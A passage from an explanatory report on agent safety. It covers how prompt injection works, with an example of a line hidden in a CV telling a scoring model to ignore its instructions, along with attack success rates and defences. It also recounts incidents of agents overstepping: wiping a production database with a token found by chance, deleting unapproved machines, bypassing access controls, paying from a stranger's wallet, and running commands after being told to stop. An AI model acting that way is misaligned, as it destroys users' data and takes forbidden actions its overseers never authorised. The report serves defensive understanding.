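# Safety and security practices for AI agents that act on a user's behalf

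## How an AI agent works and where harm can enter

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a user's goal. It works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input. The agent can send messages, make payments and change files during this loop, so a mistake can cost the user money or expose private data before anyone has checked the agent's work.

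Companies now sell such agents to the general public. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026; CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In November 2026 OpenAI added Wallet, a feature that lets the agents make purchases for the user, as Bonk reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI first released it to a limited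 number of US subscribers on the ChatGPT Pro plan, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026).

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to reorder the printer cartridges listed on last month's emailed receipt and to tell Mike when they will arrive. The agent needs access to the user's email, a shop's website, a means of payment and a way to send a message.

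### The parts of an agent

Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The model does the reasoning. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text, which may be a reply to the user or a request to use a tool.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, uses the term for all the software infrastructure around the model, while Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, such as a rule never to submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. The two senses are compatible because the software gives the model those instructions.

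Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox, clicking on a page or sending a message. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, a model with no tools could read a receipt but not file it. A connector is a tool that links the agent to an outside service, and many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. An agent on a work laptop inside a company network can access different data from the same agent on a personal phone, and more may be at stake.

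Anthropic separates the four components because a well-trained model can still do damage through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, though public debate mostly concerns the model. In the cartridge errand, for example, whether a mistaken order costs forty dollars or four thousand depends largely on the payment tool and any limit the developer has set, and hardly at all on how well the model reasons.

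### One errand, step by step

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) follows an agent's work from the first input to the output on the user's screen and names a security risk at each stage. The cartridge errand passes through all of these stages.

An agent's work begins with input. The user's request is short and leaves much unspecified. For example, there may be two receipts from last month, or three people called Mike in the address book. The agent may also take in material the user did not type, such as recent documents or the state of an open application. The system has to distinguish the user's commands from all other input and, if several people share the agent, identify who gave each command and what permissions that person has.

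The harness then builds a prompt from the user's request, the contents of the agent's memory, descriptions of the available tools, and the developer's system instructions, which set out the agent's purpose and limits. Developers try to mark clearly where each element begins and ends, which matters because some of the text may come from third parties. Even a tool's description can be deceptive if a third party wrote it.

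From this prompt the model produces a plan to search the mail, open the receipt, find the same cartridges on the shop's site, order them, note the delivery date, and write to Mike. Planning is probabilistic, so the same request may lead to different plans, and some will rest on a misreading. Díaz and colleagues add that every turn of the loop brings another chance of flawed logic or hijacking, and that errors can compound. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, slips are independent, and the agent never corrects one, a twenty-step task has about an 82% chance of finishing without a slip.

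The model then makes its first tool call. It writes a request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a search for "cartridge" in last month's messages, and the harness, not the model, runs the search. A bad plan starts to have effects in the world at this stage, and how harmful they can be depends on what the tool can do. A mail connector that can search may also be able to delete and forward messages, although this errand needs neither.

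The harness adds the search results to the prompt, and the model reads them before choosing the next step. These results include text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. The search returns the real receipt along with any other message that matches, so an outsider can reach the agent by sending an email with "cartridge receipt" in the subject line. The shop's website adds more outside text, including product descriptions and customer reviews. The site can also lead to harm without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues point out that an agent may misunderstand what a button or form on a complex page does, and so buy something by accident or submit data it should not. Here, the agent could sign the user up for a monthly cartridge subscription instead of placing a single order.

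Once the agent has paid, it writes to Mike. Díaz and colleagues use nearly the same example to show how harm can occur without an attacker. An agent told to "email Mike about the project update" picks the wrong contact and shares sensitive information with that person. Even if the agent picks the right Mike, it can share too much, for example by forwarding the whole receipt, including the home address, when he only needed the delivery date.

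The agent may then save something to memory, such as the fact that the user buys cartridges from this shop. If it summarises a malicious document and saves an instruction planted there as a fact, that instruction can affect unrelated tasks weeks later. Finally, the application displays the agent's answer. If it doesn't clean the text first, displaying it can leak data. For example, the answer may contain an image whose web address includes private information. When the user's browser fetches the image, it sends that information to whoever runs the server.

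### Why text can act as an instruction

Several of these entry points are open to prompt injection, in which text that the model treats as instructions diverts it from what the user wants. The Frontier Model Forum calls the attack direct when a user enters the malicious text and indirect when the system retrieves it from a webpage, document or tool output. Indirect injection is more troublesome for agents that read mail and browse the web, because the attacker needs no access to the agent.

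The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, a much older attack on websites that paste visitors' text into database commands. A visitor who types a fragment of a command where the site expected a name can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

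David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no built-in way to separate commands from data. A model receives the system instructions, the user's request, the receipt and the shop's page as a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. In the post's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

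Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking outside content so that it stands out. But David C thinks these methods impose a distinction between instructions and outside content on a technology that has no such distinction built in, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Díaz and colleagues also say that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt.

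David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The agent in the cartridge errand fits this description because someone who sends the user an email containing malicious instructions cannot read the user's inbox or spend the user's money, but the agent can do both. On this view, a designer should assume that a successful injection could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

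### Two kinds of safeguard

If nobody can make the model itself fully reliable, some of the protection has to come from elsewhere. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces, and it gives the same answer whatever the model has been persuaded of. A payment tool that rejects any order above a fixed sum is one example. Another is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. A model-based defence relies on an AI model's judgement, and so works most of the time but not always. Training the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions falls under this heading, and so does running a second, smaller model that looks for signs of attack in incoming text. (Google's term for this second group is "reasoning-based" defences; the Frontier Model Forum's is "probabilistic" controls.)

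Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for one model, Claude Opus 4.7, on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants, was roughly 0.1% for single attempts and about 5–6% when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. These are good results, but a low average can be too reassuring because attackers can keep trying. At 0.1%, a million separate attempts would still yield about a thousand successes. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model affect what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment determine what it can do.

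Rules, by contrast, hold reliably but take little account of context. Díaz and colleagues observe that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wants and sometimes the theft of that document. The cartridge errand requires reading mail and then sending a message, so a flat ban on that sequence would stop the errand as well as a thief. Google, like the other developers, therefore combines the two kinds.

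### Likelihood and reach

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do if it failed or were hijacked. Expected loss is roughly the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it causes. By that measure, an agent that fails half as often as its predecessor but can do four times the damage when it fails is twice as risky.

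Anthropic reports roughly this trend. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage from a failure has grown as models have become more capable and gained more access. A year before its post, the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of the post such access was routine.

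The harm a planted instruction can do depends partly on the agent's permissions. Suppose one version of the cartridge agent can read only messages from the shop, pay only that shop and write only to people in the address book, while another has the full mailbox, a saved credit card and permission to email anyone. They might both follow the same planted instruction equally often, but the first could order unwanted toner, while the second could send years of correspondence to a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same comparison between a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions and one with broad access to files and stored passwords.

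A single figure for damage doesn't show whether the user can undo it. While preparing Operator, an early web-browsing agent, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by the severity of the possible harm and by how easily someone could reverse it, according to its *Operator System Card* (2025). For example, a user can usually return the wrong cartridges to a shop but can't take back an email that the wrong person has read.

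Limiting an agent's access reduces the harm it can cause if something goes wrong, but also makes the agent less useful. For example, an assistant needs to see a receipt to reorder from it.

### Three sources of harm

The *Operator System Card* sorted the causes of harm by which party was "misaligned": the user, the model or the website. Anthropic's later scheme similarly lists user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Google's two main risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, are outcomes that any of these three causes can lead to.

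First, the model can err. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order, the two most obvious ways the cartridge errand could go wrong. That was in January 2025, and models have improved enormously since, but Anthropic finds that more capable models, while making fewer mistakes, are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. If the shop had no cartridges left, a weak agent might give up, while a strong one might open an account with another seller without being asked.

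Second, an outsider can manipulate the agent through the email with the tempting subject line, a review on the shop's page or a tool with a false description. Anthropic also includes conventional attacks on the software around the model in this category.

Third, the user can direct the agent to do harm, for example by having it order goods on someone else's card. Anthropic includes malicious instructions here and also careless ones, as when a user tells an agent to run a destructive command without understanding what it does.

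The cause matters because many safeguards work against only one or two of the three. A request for confirmation may catch the wrong Mike, but it won't stop a user who intends to commit fraud and will press "approve". The protection from limits on the environment depends less on the cause. In Anthropic's example, a password or access key never enters the sandbox, so the agent cannot leak it, whether the attempt originates with a user, an attacker or the model itself.

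## What Google says agentic products must guard against

Google published its first list of safety priorities for agents in December 2024, when it launched the Gemini 2.0 model. It has since added a security paper, a set of principles for Android phones and a guide for outside developers. The 2024 list was mostly research aims for a few prototypes. By late 2026 many of those aims had become product features, although developers have to switch some on.

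### Research aims for three prototypes

Alongside Gemini 2.0, Google showed three experimental agents: Project Astra, a general assistant that testers used on Android phones; Project Mariner, which operated a web browser; and Jules, which wrote code. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Demis Hassabis (2024) called their development "exploratory and gradual". Trusted testers tried the agents before the public could, and Google's Responsibility and Safety Committee, a long-standing internal review group, helped identify risks. Google also used Gemini for red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. With the new model, this process could also generate tests and training data to reduce the risks it found.

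With Astra, Google was exploring ways to stop users from accidentally sharing sensitive information, and it already let them delete their sessions. It was also researching how to keep agents from taking actions their users had not intended. With Mariner, it was training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over any that third parties had hidden in emails, documents or websites. Following those hidden instructions could expose the user to fraud or phishing.

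Only a few of the controls Hassabis described were already working. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active browser tab, and it asked for final confirmation before sensitive actions such as a purchase. The others were still in development, and later tests showed that the ranking of instructions still needed a lot of work. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, attacked its own models in an email scenario with a method that generates many malicious texts, discards the ones that fail and keeps refining the promising ones. According to SecurityWeek, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presented as the company's most secure model family to date.

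### Two risks and three principles

In May 2025 Díaz and colleagues organised Google's thinking around two risks and three principles.

Rogue actions are "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" actions by an agent, whether or not an attacker is involved. Sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorised revelation of private information. Attackers usually cause it by getting the agent to retrieve the data and then send it out, for example in a web address the agent visits or in a code commit message. The damage is often permanent. The two risks overlap. For example, an agent that emails a confidential update to the wrong Mike has both taken a rogue action and disclosed sensitive data.

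Under the principle of human control, every agent has a defined set of people who may instruct it, and the system must reliably distinguish their instructions from all other input. It must also get explicit confirmation from a person before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising a significant payment or changing security settings. An agent shared by a team needs its own identity and clear rules about who may see and do what, or one member could trigger an action that affects another. Anyone who receives a custom prompt from a colleague should be able to see how it might change the agent's behaviour. The controls are consent mechanisms, separate agent identities and secure channels for the user's commands.

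The principle of limited powers extends least privilege, the older security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Díaz and colleagues also want an agent's permissions to change with the task. An agent built for research should have no power to modify financial accounts, and a general-purpose agent should lose the ability to delete files while it helps with a short story. The agent must not be able to raise its own permissions, and the user must be able to inspect and revoke them. Developers can enforce these limits with sandboxes, credentials that cover only certain services or actions, and a policy engine, which is software that checks each proposed action against fixed rules.

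The third principle is that people must be able to observe what an agent does and, where feasible, how it plans. Developers should log the agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it called, the details it supplied to them and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning, while protecting any private data in the logs. They should also label each action by its effects, such as whether it only reads data or changes something, so that automated checks and human reviewers can tell harmless calls from risky ones. Users should be able to see which sources the agent consulted and what it intends to do.

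Google supports these measures with continuous testing. It reruns old attacks to confirm that earlier fixes still work, tries variations on known attacks, and works with its own red teams and outside researchers.

### Two outside assessments

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* that Google called the paper an "aspirational framework". The description is fair, because nobody yet knows how to meet some of its requirements.

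Willison objects most to the questions Díaz and colleagues put to developers, such as whether their agent can clearly distinguish trusted user input from untrusted content. Willison thinks the only correct answer is no, so the question implies a solution that does not exist. Díaz and colleagues concede this shortly afterwards, but their principle of human control still requires the system to make the distinction reliably.

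The two positions are compatible if the requirement applies to the software around the model. That software can record which words the user typed and which came from an email, even though it cannot force the model to obey only the user's. A policy engine can then act on that record. For example, if the agent has just read something from a suspicious source, the engine can hold an outgoing email until the user approves it. Willison likes this part of the paper, partly because the engine asks for confirmation only when an action is risky, and people who have to approve everything soon click "yes" to everything.

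Willison contrasts Google's paper with a stricter one by other researchers on design patterns for agents. It requires that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. Google's framework has no such absolute rule, so it allows agents to do more useful work but also leaves them more open to attack. The cartridge agent, for instance, has to read a receipt and a shop's page before it can order anything.

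Willison also doubts that safeguards which rely on an AI model's judgement are worth adding, since they cannot provide guarantees. Díaz and colleagues answer that models can recognise harmful patterns that fixed rules miss, and that they make attacks harder and more expensive. The fall from 99.8% to 53.6% supports the second claim, but that defence alone would not adequately protect a bank account. Díaz and colleagues agree that such defences are not enough by themselves for critical or irreversible actions, so the dispute is over whether they add enough to be worth having.

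Willison finds the idea of permissions that change with the task intriguing but thinks it would be hard to build. Willison can think of only one way to do it, which is to add more layers of AI that adjust the permissions, and a prompt injection could influence those layers too.

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling (the systematic study of what can go wrong in a system), is more favourable in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He reads the paper as a high-level threat model that developers can use as a template and customers can use to decide whether they need extra protections of their own. He teases Google for announcing that "agent powers must have limitations", but observes that no one seems to have said so about MCP. MCP lacks strong authentication, so developers have to design their own, and he expects many to do it badly.

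Shostack's main complaint is that the paper leaves unclear who has to do what. Its passage on testing reads like an account of Google's own practice, but Shostack thinks most of it describes work that Google's customers must do. The word "alignment" is also ambiguous, because Díaz and colleagues use it for an agent whose actions match the user's intent, while Google DeepMind has elsewhere tied it to society's goals or the developer's intent. Shostack asks whose interests the agent would serve if the travel company Expedia used Gemini to buy a customer a ticket. Díaz and colleagues do not address such conflicts. They give developers many questions to consider but do not divide the work between developers and Google. Some of Google's later documents are more specific.

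### Principles for Android phones

In May 2026 Google published principles for Gemini Intelligence, a group of features that can operate apps and fill in forms on an Android phone. *Android's Agentic Future* lists them as explicit user control, comprehensive data protection and operational transparency. User control and transparency closely match the 2025 principles of human controllers and observable actions. The 2025 principle of limited powers is no longer listed separately, but user control includes some limits. Gemini can access only the apps the user has allowed, and it starts automating a task only when the user tells it to.

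Data protection matters especially for features such as Magic Cue, which work in the background and offer suggestions based on the user's personal information. Google isolates this data during processing with technologies including Private Compute Core on the phone and Private AI Compute in the cloud.

Google had not yet released several of these protections when it announced them. It said users would be able to turn on automation for individual apps "later this year" and would "soon" have a record of which AI assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. It was still building Android's new safeguards against prompt injection, which it compared to existing protections in its Chrome browser. Google also said Gemini "is designed to" require confirmation before it makes a purchase, but that wording doesn't make clear whether ordinary software enforces the rule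 or the model is only trained to ask for confirmation.

Outsiders can check at least some of Google's claims about data. The company has published the code for key parts of its AI security architecture and had third-party experts audit them. It also makes these parts "binary transparent", so outsiders can verify that the software on a phone matches the version Google has made public.

### Guidance for developers who let Gemini use a computer

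Google also sells tools for building agents. One of them, Computer Use, has Gemini propose clicks and keystrokes based on screenshots, and the developer's software carries them out. Google released the first version on 7 October 2025 with two differing descriptions of its risks.

Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) names three risks, which are intentional misuse by users, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injections and scams on the web. It refers readers to the model's "System Card" for more. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), published the same day, instead lists intentional adversarial misuse, unintentional failures, and the release of sensitive or harmful information. The card gives prompt injection as its example of adversarial misuse and has no separate category for malicious users. A developer working from the card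 alone could easily plan for hostile websites and overlook hostile users. The card also reports how well the model completes tasks on several benchmarks, but not how often it fails in any of the three ways.

In June 2026 Google built its computer use tool into Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its main models. Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, reported that Google had used adversarial training to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This training exposes a model to examples of attacks and teaches it the safe response. Google also added two optional safeguards for businesses, one that requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions and another that stops the task if it detects an indirect injection. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that Google had not backed its statement about adversarial training with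 published research or red-team results.

The developer guide, Google's *Computer use*, recommended seven practices as of late October 2026:

- Ask the user for approval whenever Google's safety service requires it, and write further instructions about when the agent must stop and ask.
- Run the agent in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine or a browser profile with limited permissions.
- Clean any text that users supply before it enters the prompt, as an addition to the sandbox and never a replacement for it.
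- Use content filters to check inputs, tool results and replies for unsuitable material, prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).
- Control which websites the agent can visit. A list of banned sites is a good start, and a list of permitted sites is more secure.
- Keep logs of prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety verdicts and the actions the software actually carried out.
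- Start each task from a known, clean state where possible, because pop-ups and changed layouts can confuse the model.

The guide largely addresses Shostack's complaint. Google supplies the model and a safety service that marks a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. The developer builds the rest, including the screen where the user approves or rejects an action. The guide's sample Python function for this step is only a placeholder. It prints the reason for the request and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer, so if a careless developer left it unchanged, the agent would approve its own actions.

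The safety service covers seven kinds of action: payments, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, consent to cookies and privacy prompts, and acceptance of legal terms. Developers can disable some of these checks. In Google's example, a developer turns off the check on file changes so that the agent can archive old logs. A separate feature, off by default, scans screenshots for hidden instructions. According to the 2025 card, Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing human confirmation "where it is required", so how much this protects users depends on what Google requires.

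In September 2026 Google was still warning that the tool was a preview and might contain errors and security vulnerabilities. It advised developers not to use the tool for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where serious errors could not be corrected, though much of what people want from a personal agent involves at least one of these.

### Statements from autumn 2026

By 2026 Google no longer described prompt injection as something better training would fix. In April Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. In October Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* set out research directions for agents that people can trust. It draws on Contextual Integrity, the theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends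 on the norms of the setting. For instance, it is appropriate for the delivery company to see the home address on the cartridge receipt but not for Mike to see it, and a fixed list of private data would not capture that difference.

In November, Google previewed a product that tries to make such judgements automatically. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a checkpoint outside the agent where a separate language model examines each tool call before it runs. The model compares the call with the user's request and with rules that a company's legal or compliance team has written in plain language. If the call fails either check, the system replaces it with a denial. In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, so the model allows an email to the controller and blocks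 one to an outside investor. If hidden text in a planning document instructs the agent to delete draft forecasts, the model blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

This resembles the arrangement that worried Willison, in which one AI layer decides what another may do. The judge can stop a hijacked agent because it is separate from the agent. But the judge is also a language model and bases its decisions partly on the conversation, so text planted there might influence it as well. Google acknowledges that the judge's verdicts may vary, recommends a trial period before companies enforce them, and advises keeping other controls in place. The checkpoint also skips any response that the model streams, or delivers piece by piece.

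The two checks partly resolve Shostack's question about whose interests come first. In a business that uses the product, company rules can override a user's wishes. But the checks would not help an Expedia customer whose interests conflicted with the company's rules.

Google has continued to release its products gradually. Gemini Spark, a personal agent that can run continuously, went to trusted testers first, with a beta planned for US subscribers to the AI Ultra plan, according to Digital Watch's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 with advanced agentic AI capabilities*. Google initially gave its newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a select group of cyber defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts among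 the model's safeguards, which can be used against users who intend harm.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table matches Google's priorities to the risks they answer and the mechanisms that carry them out.

| Priority | Stated in | Risk it answers | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | 2024, 2026 | Failures that earlier testing missed | Trusted testers first, then a wider group |
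| Internal review and red teaming | 2024, 2025 | Weaknesses nobody has found yet | Review committee, AI-generated tests, simulated attacks |
| Protection against oversharing | 2024, 2026 | Users giving away sensitive data | Deletable sessions, opt-in connections |
| User's instructions above planted ones | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Rogue actions and leaks through prompt injection | Adversarial training, optional scan of screenshots |
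| Human controllers; explicit user control | 2025, 2026 | Rogue actions, with or without an attacker | Agent identities, confirmation before critical actions |
| Limited powers | 2025, 2026 | The damage from any rogue action or leak | Narrow credentials, policy engine, sandbox, lists of permitted sites |
| Comprehensive data protection | 2026 | Sensitive data disclosure | Isolated processing on the phone and in the cloud |
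| Observable actions; operational transparency | 2025, 2026 | Rogue actions and leaks that go unnoticed | Logs, labels on actions, progress displays |
| Prevention of misuse | 2025, 2026 | Users who direct an agent to do harm | Blocked actions, monitoring, account enforcement |

Google's approach to prompt injection has changed the most. In 2024 Google hoped that its model would learn to rank instructions correctly. Since 2025 it has assumed that some attacks will get past the model, and it has put more of the protection outside it. The 2024 announcement also dealt with users who share too much private data with an agent, and the later documents add agents that disclose private data.

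Users have also become less likely to watch agents as they work. Mariner could act only in the active tab, so its user would usually have seen what it was doing. A Gemini agent on Android can keep working after the user has moved to another app, with a notification showing that it is running, and Spark can run continuously. A user who isn't watching will not notice a mistake in time to stop it, so safety depends more on the limits the developer sets in advance.

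## Unintended actions when nobody is attacking

An agent can do serious damage during an ordinary task even when nobody is attacking it. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that when Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks, most of the events it flagged involved no adversarial intent. These events often came from an agent misinterpreting a request or being overeager to achieve the user's goal.

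### Misreadings, slips and oversteps

The simplest accident is a misread request, as when an agent told to "email Mike" emails the wrong Mike in the example from Díaz and colleagues. In the cartridge errand, if last month's receipt lists four cartridges and the user has since returned one, "reorder the cartridges" could mean three or four. The agent can misread a request even when it has permission for everything it does and uses every tool correctly.

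An agent can also misinterpret a tool or web form, even when it has interpreted the request correctly. If the shop's quantity box counts packs of four, an agent trying to buy four cartridges will buy sixteen if it types "4". Asking the user how many cartridges to buy wouldn't prevent this, because the agent already has the right number.

An overeager action is a step that an agent takes to finish the user's task but that the user did not authorise. If the shop declines the user's card, an overeager agent might pay for the cartridges with another card saved in the browser, perhaps an employer's, without the user's agreement.

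Real accidents often combine these failures.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes.

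The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging area, but it wiped the live data in nine seconds.

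The next day, a Saturday, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab on the company's blog.

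Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace or project, but conceded that the process for creating tokens made it easy to end up with one that had far too much access. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab said the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite.

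They agree that the most important missing safeguard was a chance to undo the deletion. Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands, deleted the volume at once, while anyone deleting it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API command on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, that such deletions were immediate and permanent. So PocketOS was lucky to get its data back. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

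### Lost files and the wrong virtual machines

In July 2026 several users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. One of them, the technology investor Matt Shumer, lost "almost ALL" of the files on a Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Shumer had given the agent full access to the computer, and it ran a command that erases files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash.

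OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that Codex, its coding agent, had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that this usually happened when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, to point it to a temporary folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake. This was an error in using a tool, and nothing suggests that the model misunderstood what the user wanted. A sandbox that exposed only the project's files would have kept the rest of the home folder out of reach.

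OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that the user might have lost unsaved work on machine 6. Asking the user would have prevented the mistake, as would a deletion tool that accepted only the three approved names.

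### Oversteps in OpenAI's incident reports

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026. In two of them, the question of permission came up in the model's written reasoning, and the model then went ahead.

In one case, an internal model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The site blocked its first request, and the model bypassed the access controls, although its reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In the other case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test. The testers had not given it a cryptocurrency wallet, so it found one whose details were public and paid from that. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could steal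 them. Similar reasoning could lead an agent to justify using the employer's card.

*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that another of OpenAI's agents, working on a health research task in June, accessed public and non-public data on the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). A list of permitted websites might not have prevented this breach, because a health researcher has good reason to visit a portal of public statistics. The agent also needed a limit on what it could do there, such as a rule that it must stop when a site refuses access.

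After these and other incidents, OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. A consumer product that shops or books travel needs the internet, and a similar accident has already happened to a consumer. An Australian man asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant built on Claude, to get him into a busy gym class. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent found and exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says that it removed someone else from the waiting list. The booking system should have refused that request no matter who sent it, and the person removed had never agreed to let an agent do anything.

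Training may be one cause of overeagerness. Developers often use automated graders to score a model's attempts at a task, and the model learns to repeat whatever scores well. In the hospital case, the grader marked some answers correct despite how the model had obtained the data. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. Bengio was writing about OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face in July, but his argument applies to any shortcut that a grader misses.

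### Why a written prohibition is not enough

PocketOS's agent already had written safety rules, including one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. Nobody can list every destructive command in advance, and a capable agent has many ways to reach the same result.

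When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken every principle it was given. That reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model composed it afterwards. But it suggests that the model could recognise the rule's broader purpose once someone drew attention to it, and that this ability wasn't enough to prevent the deletion.

A rule in the prompt is text that the model weighs against the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes assumed an action was allowed unless the user had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. A model that does this can treat a list of bans as complete. OpenAI also found that the model could become more overeager when its instructions emphasised persistence, so an instruction such as "keep going until the job is done" may weaken the safety rules in the same prompt.

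Crane concluded that the services an agent uses must themselves enforce its limits. Software can also fail. Cursor has a mode that is meant to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, Crane recounts, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Engineers can fix such a bug, but no rewording of a prompt guarantees that a model will obey it.

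### How often agents overstep

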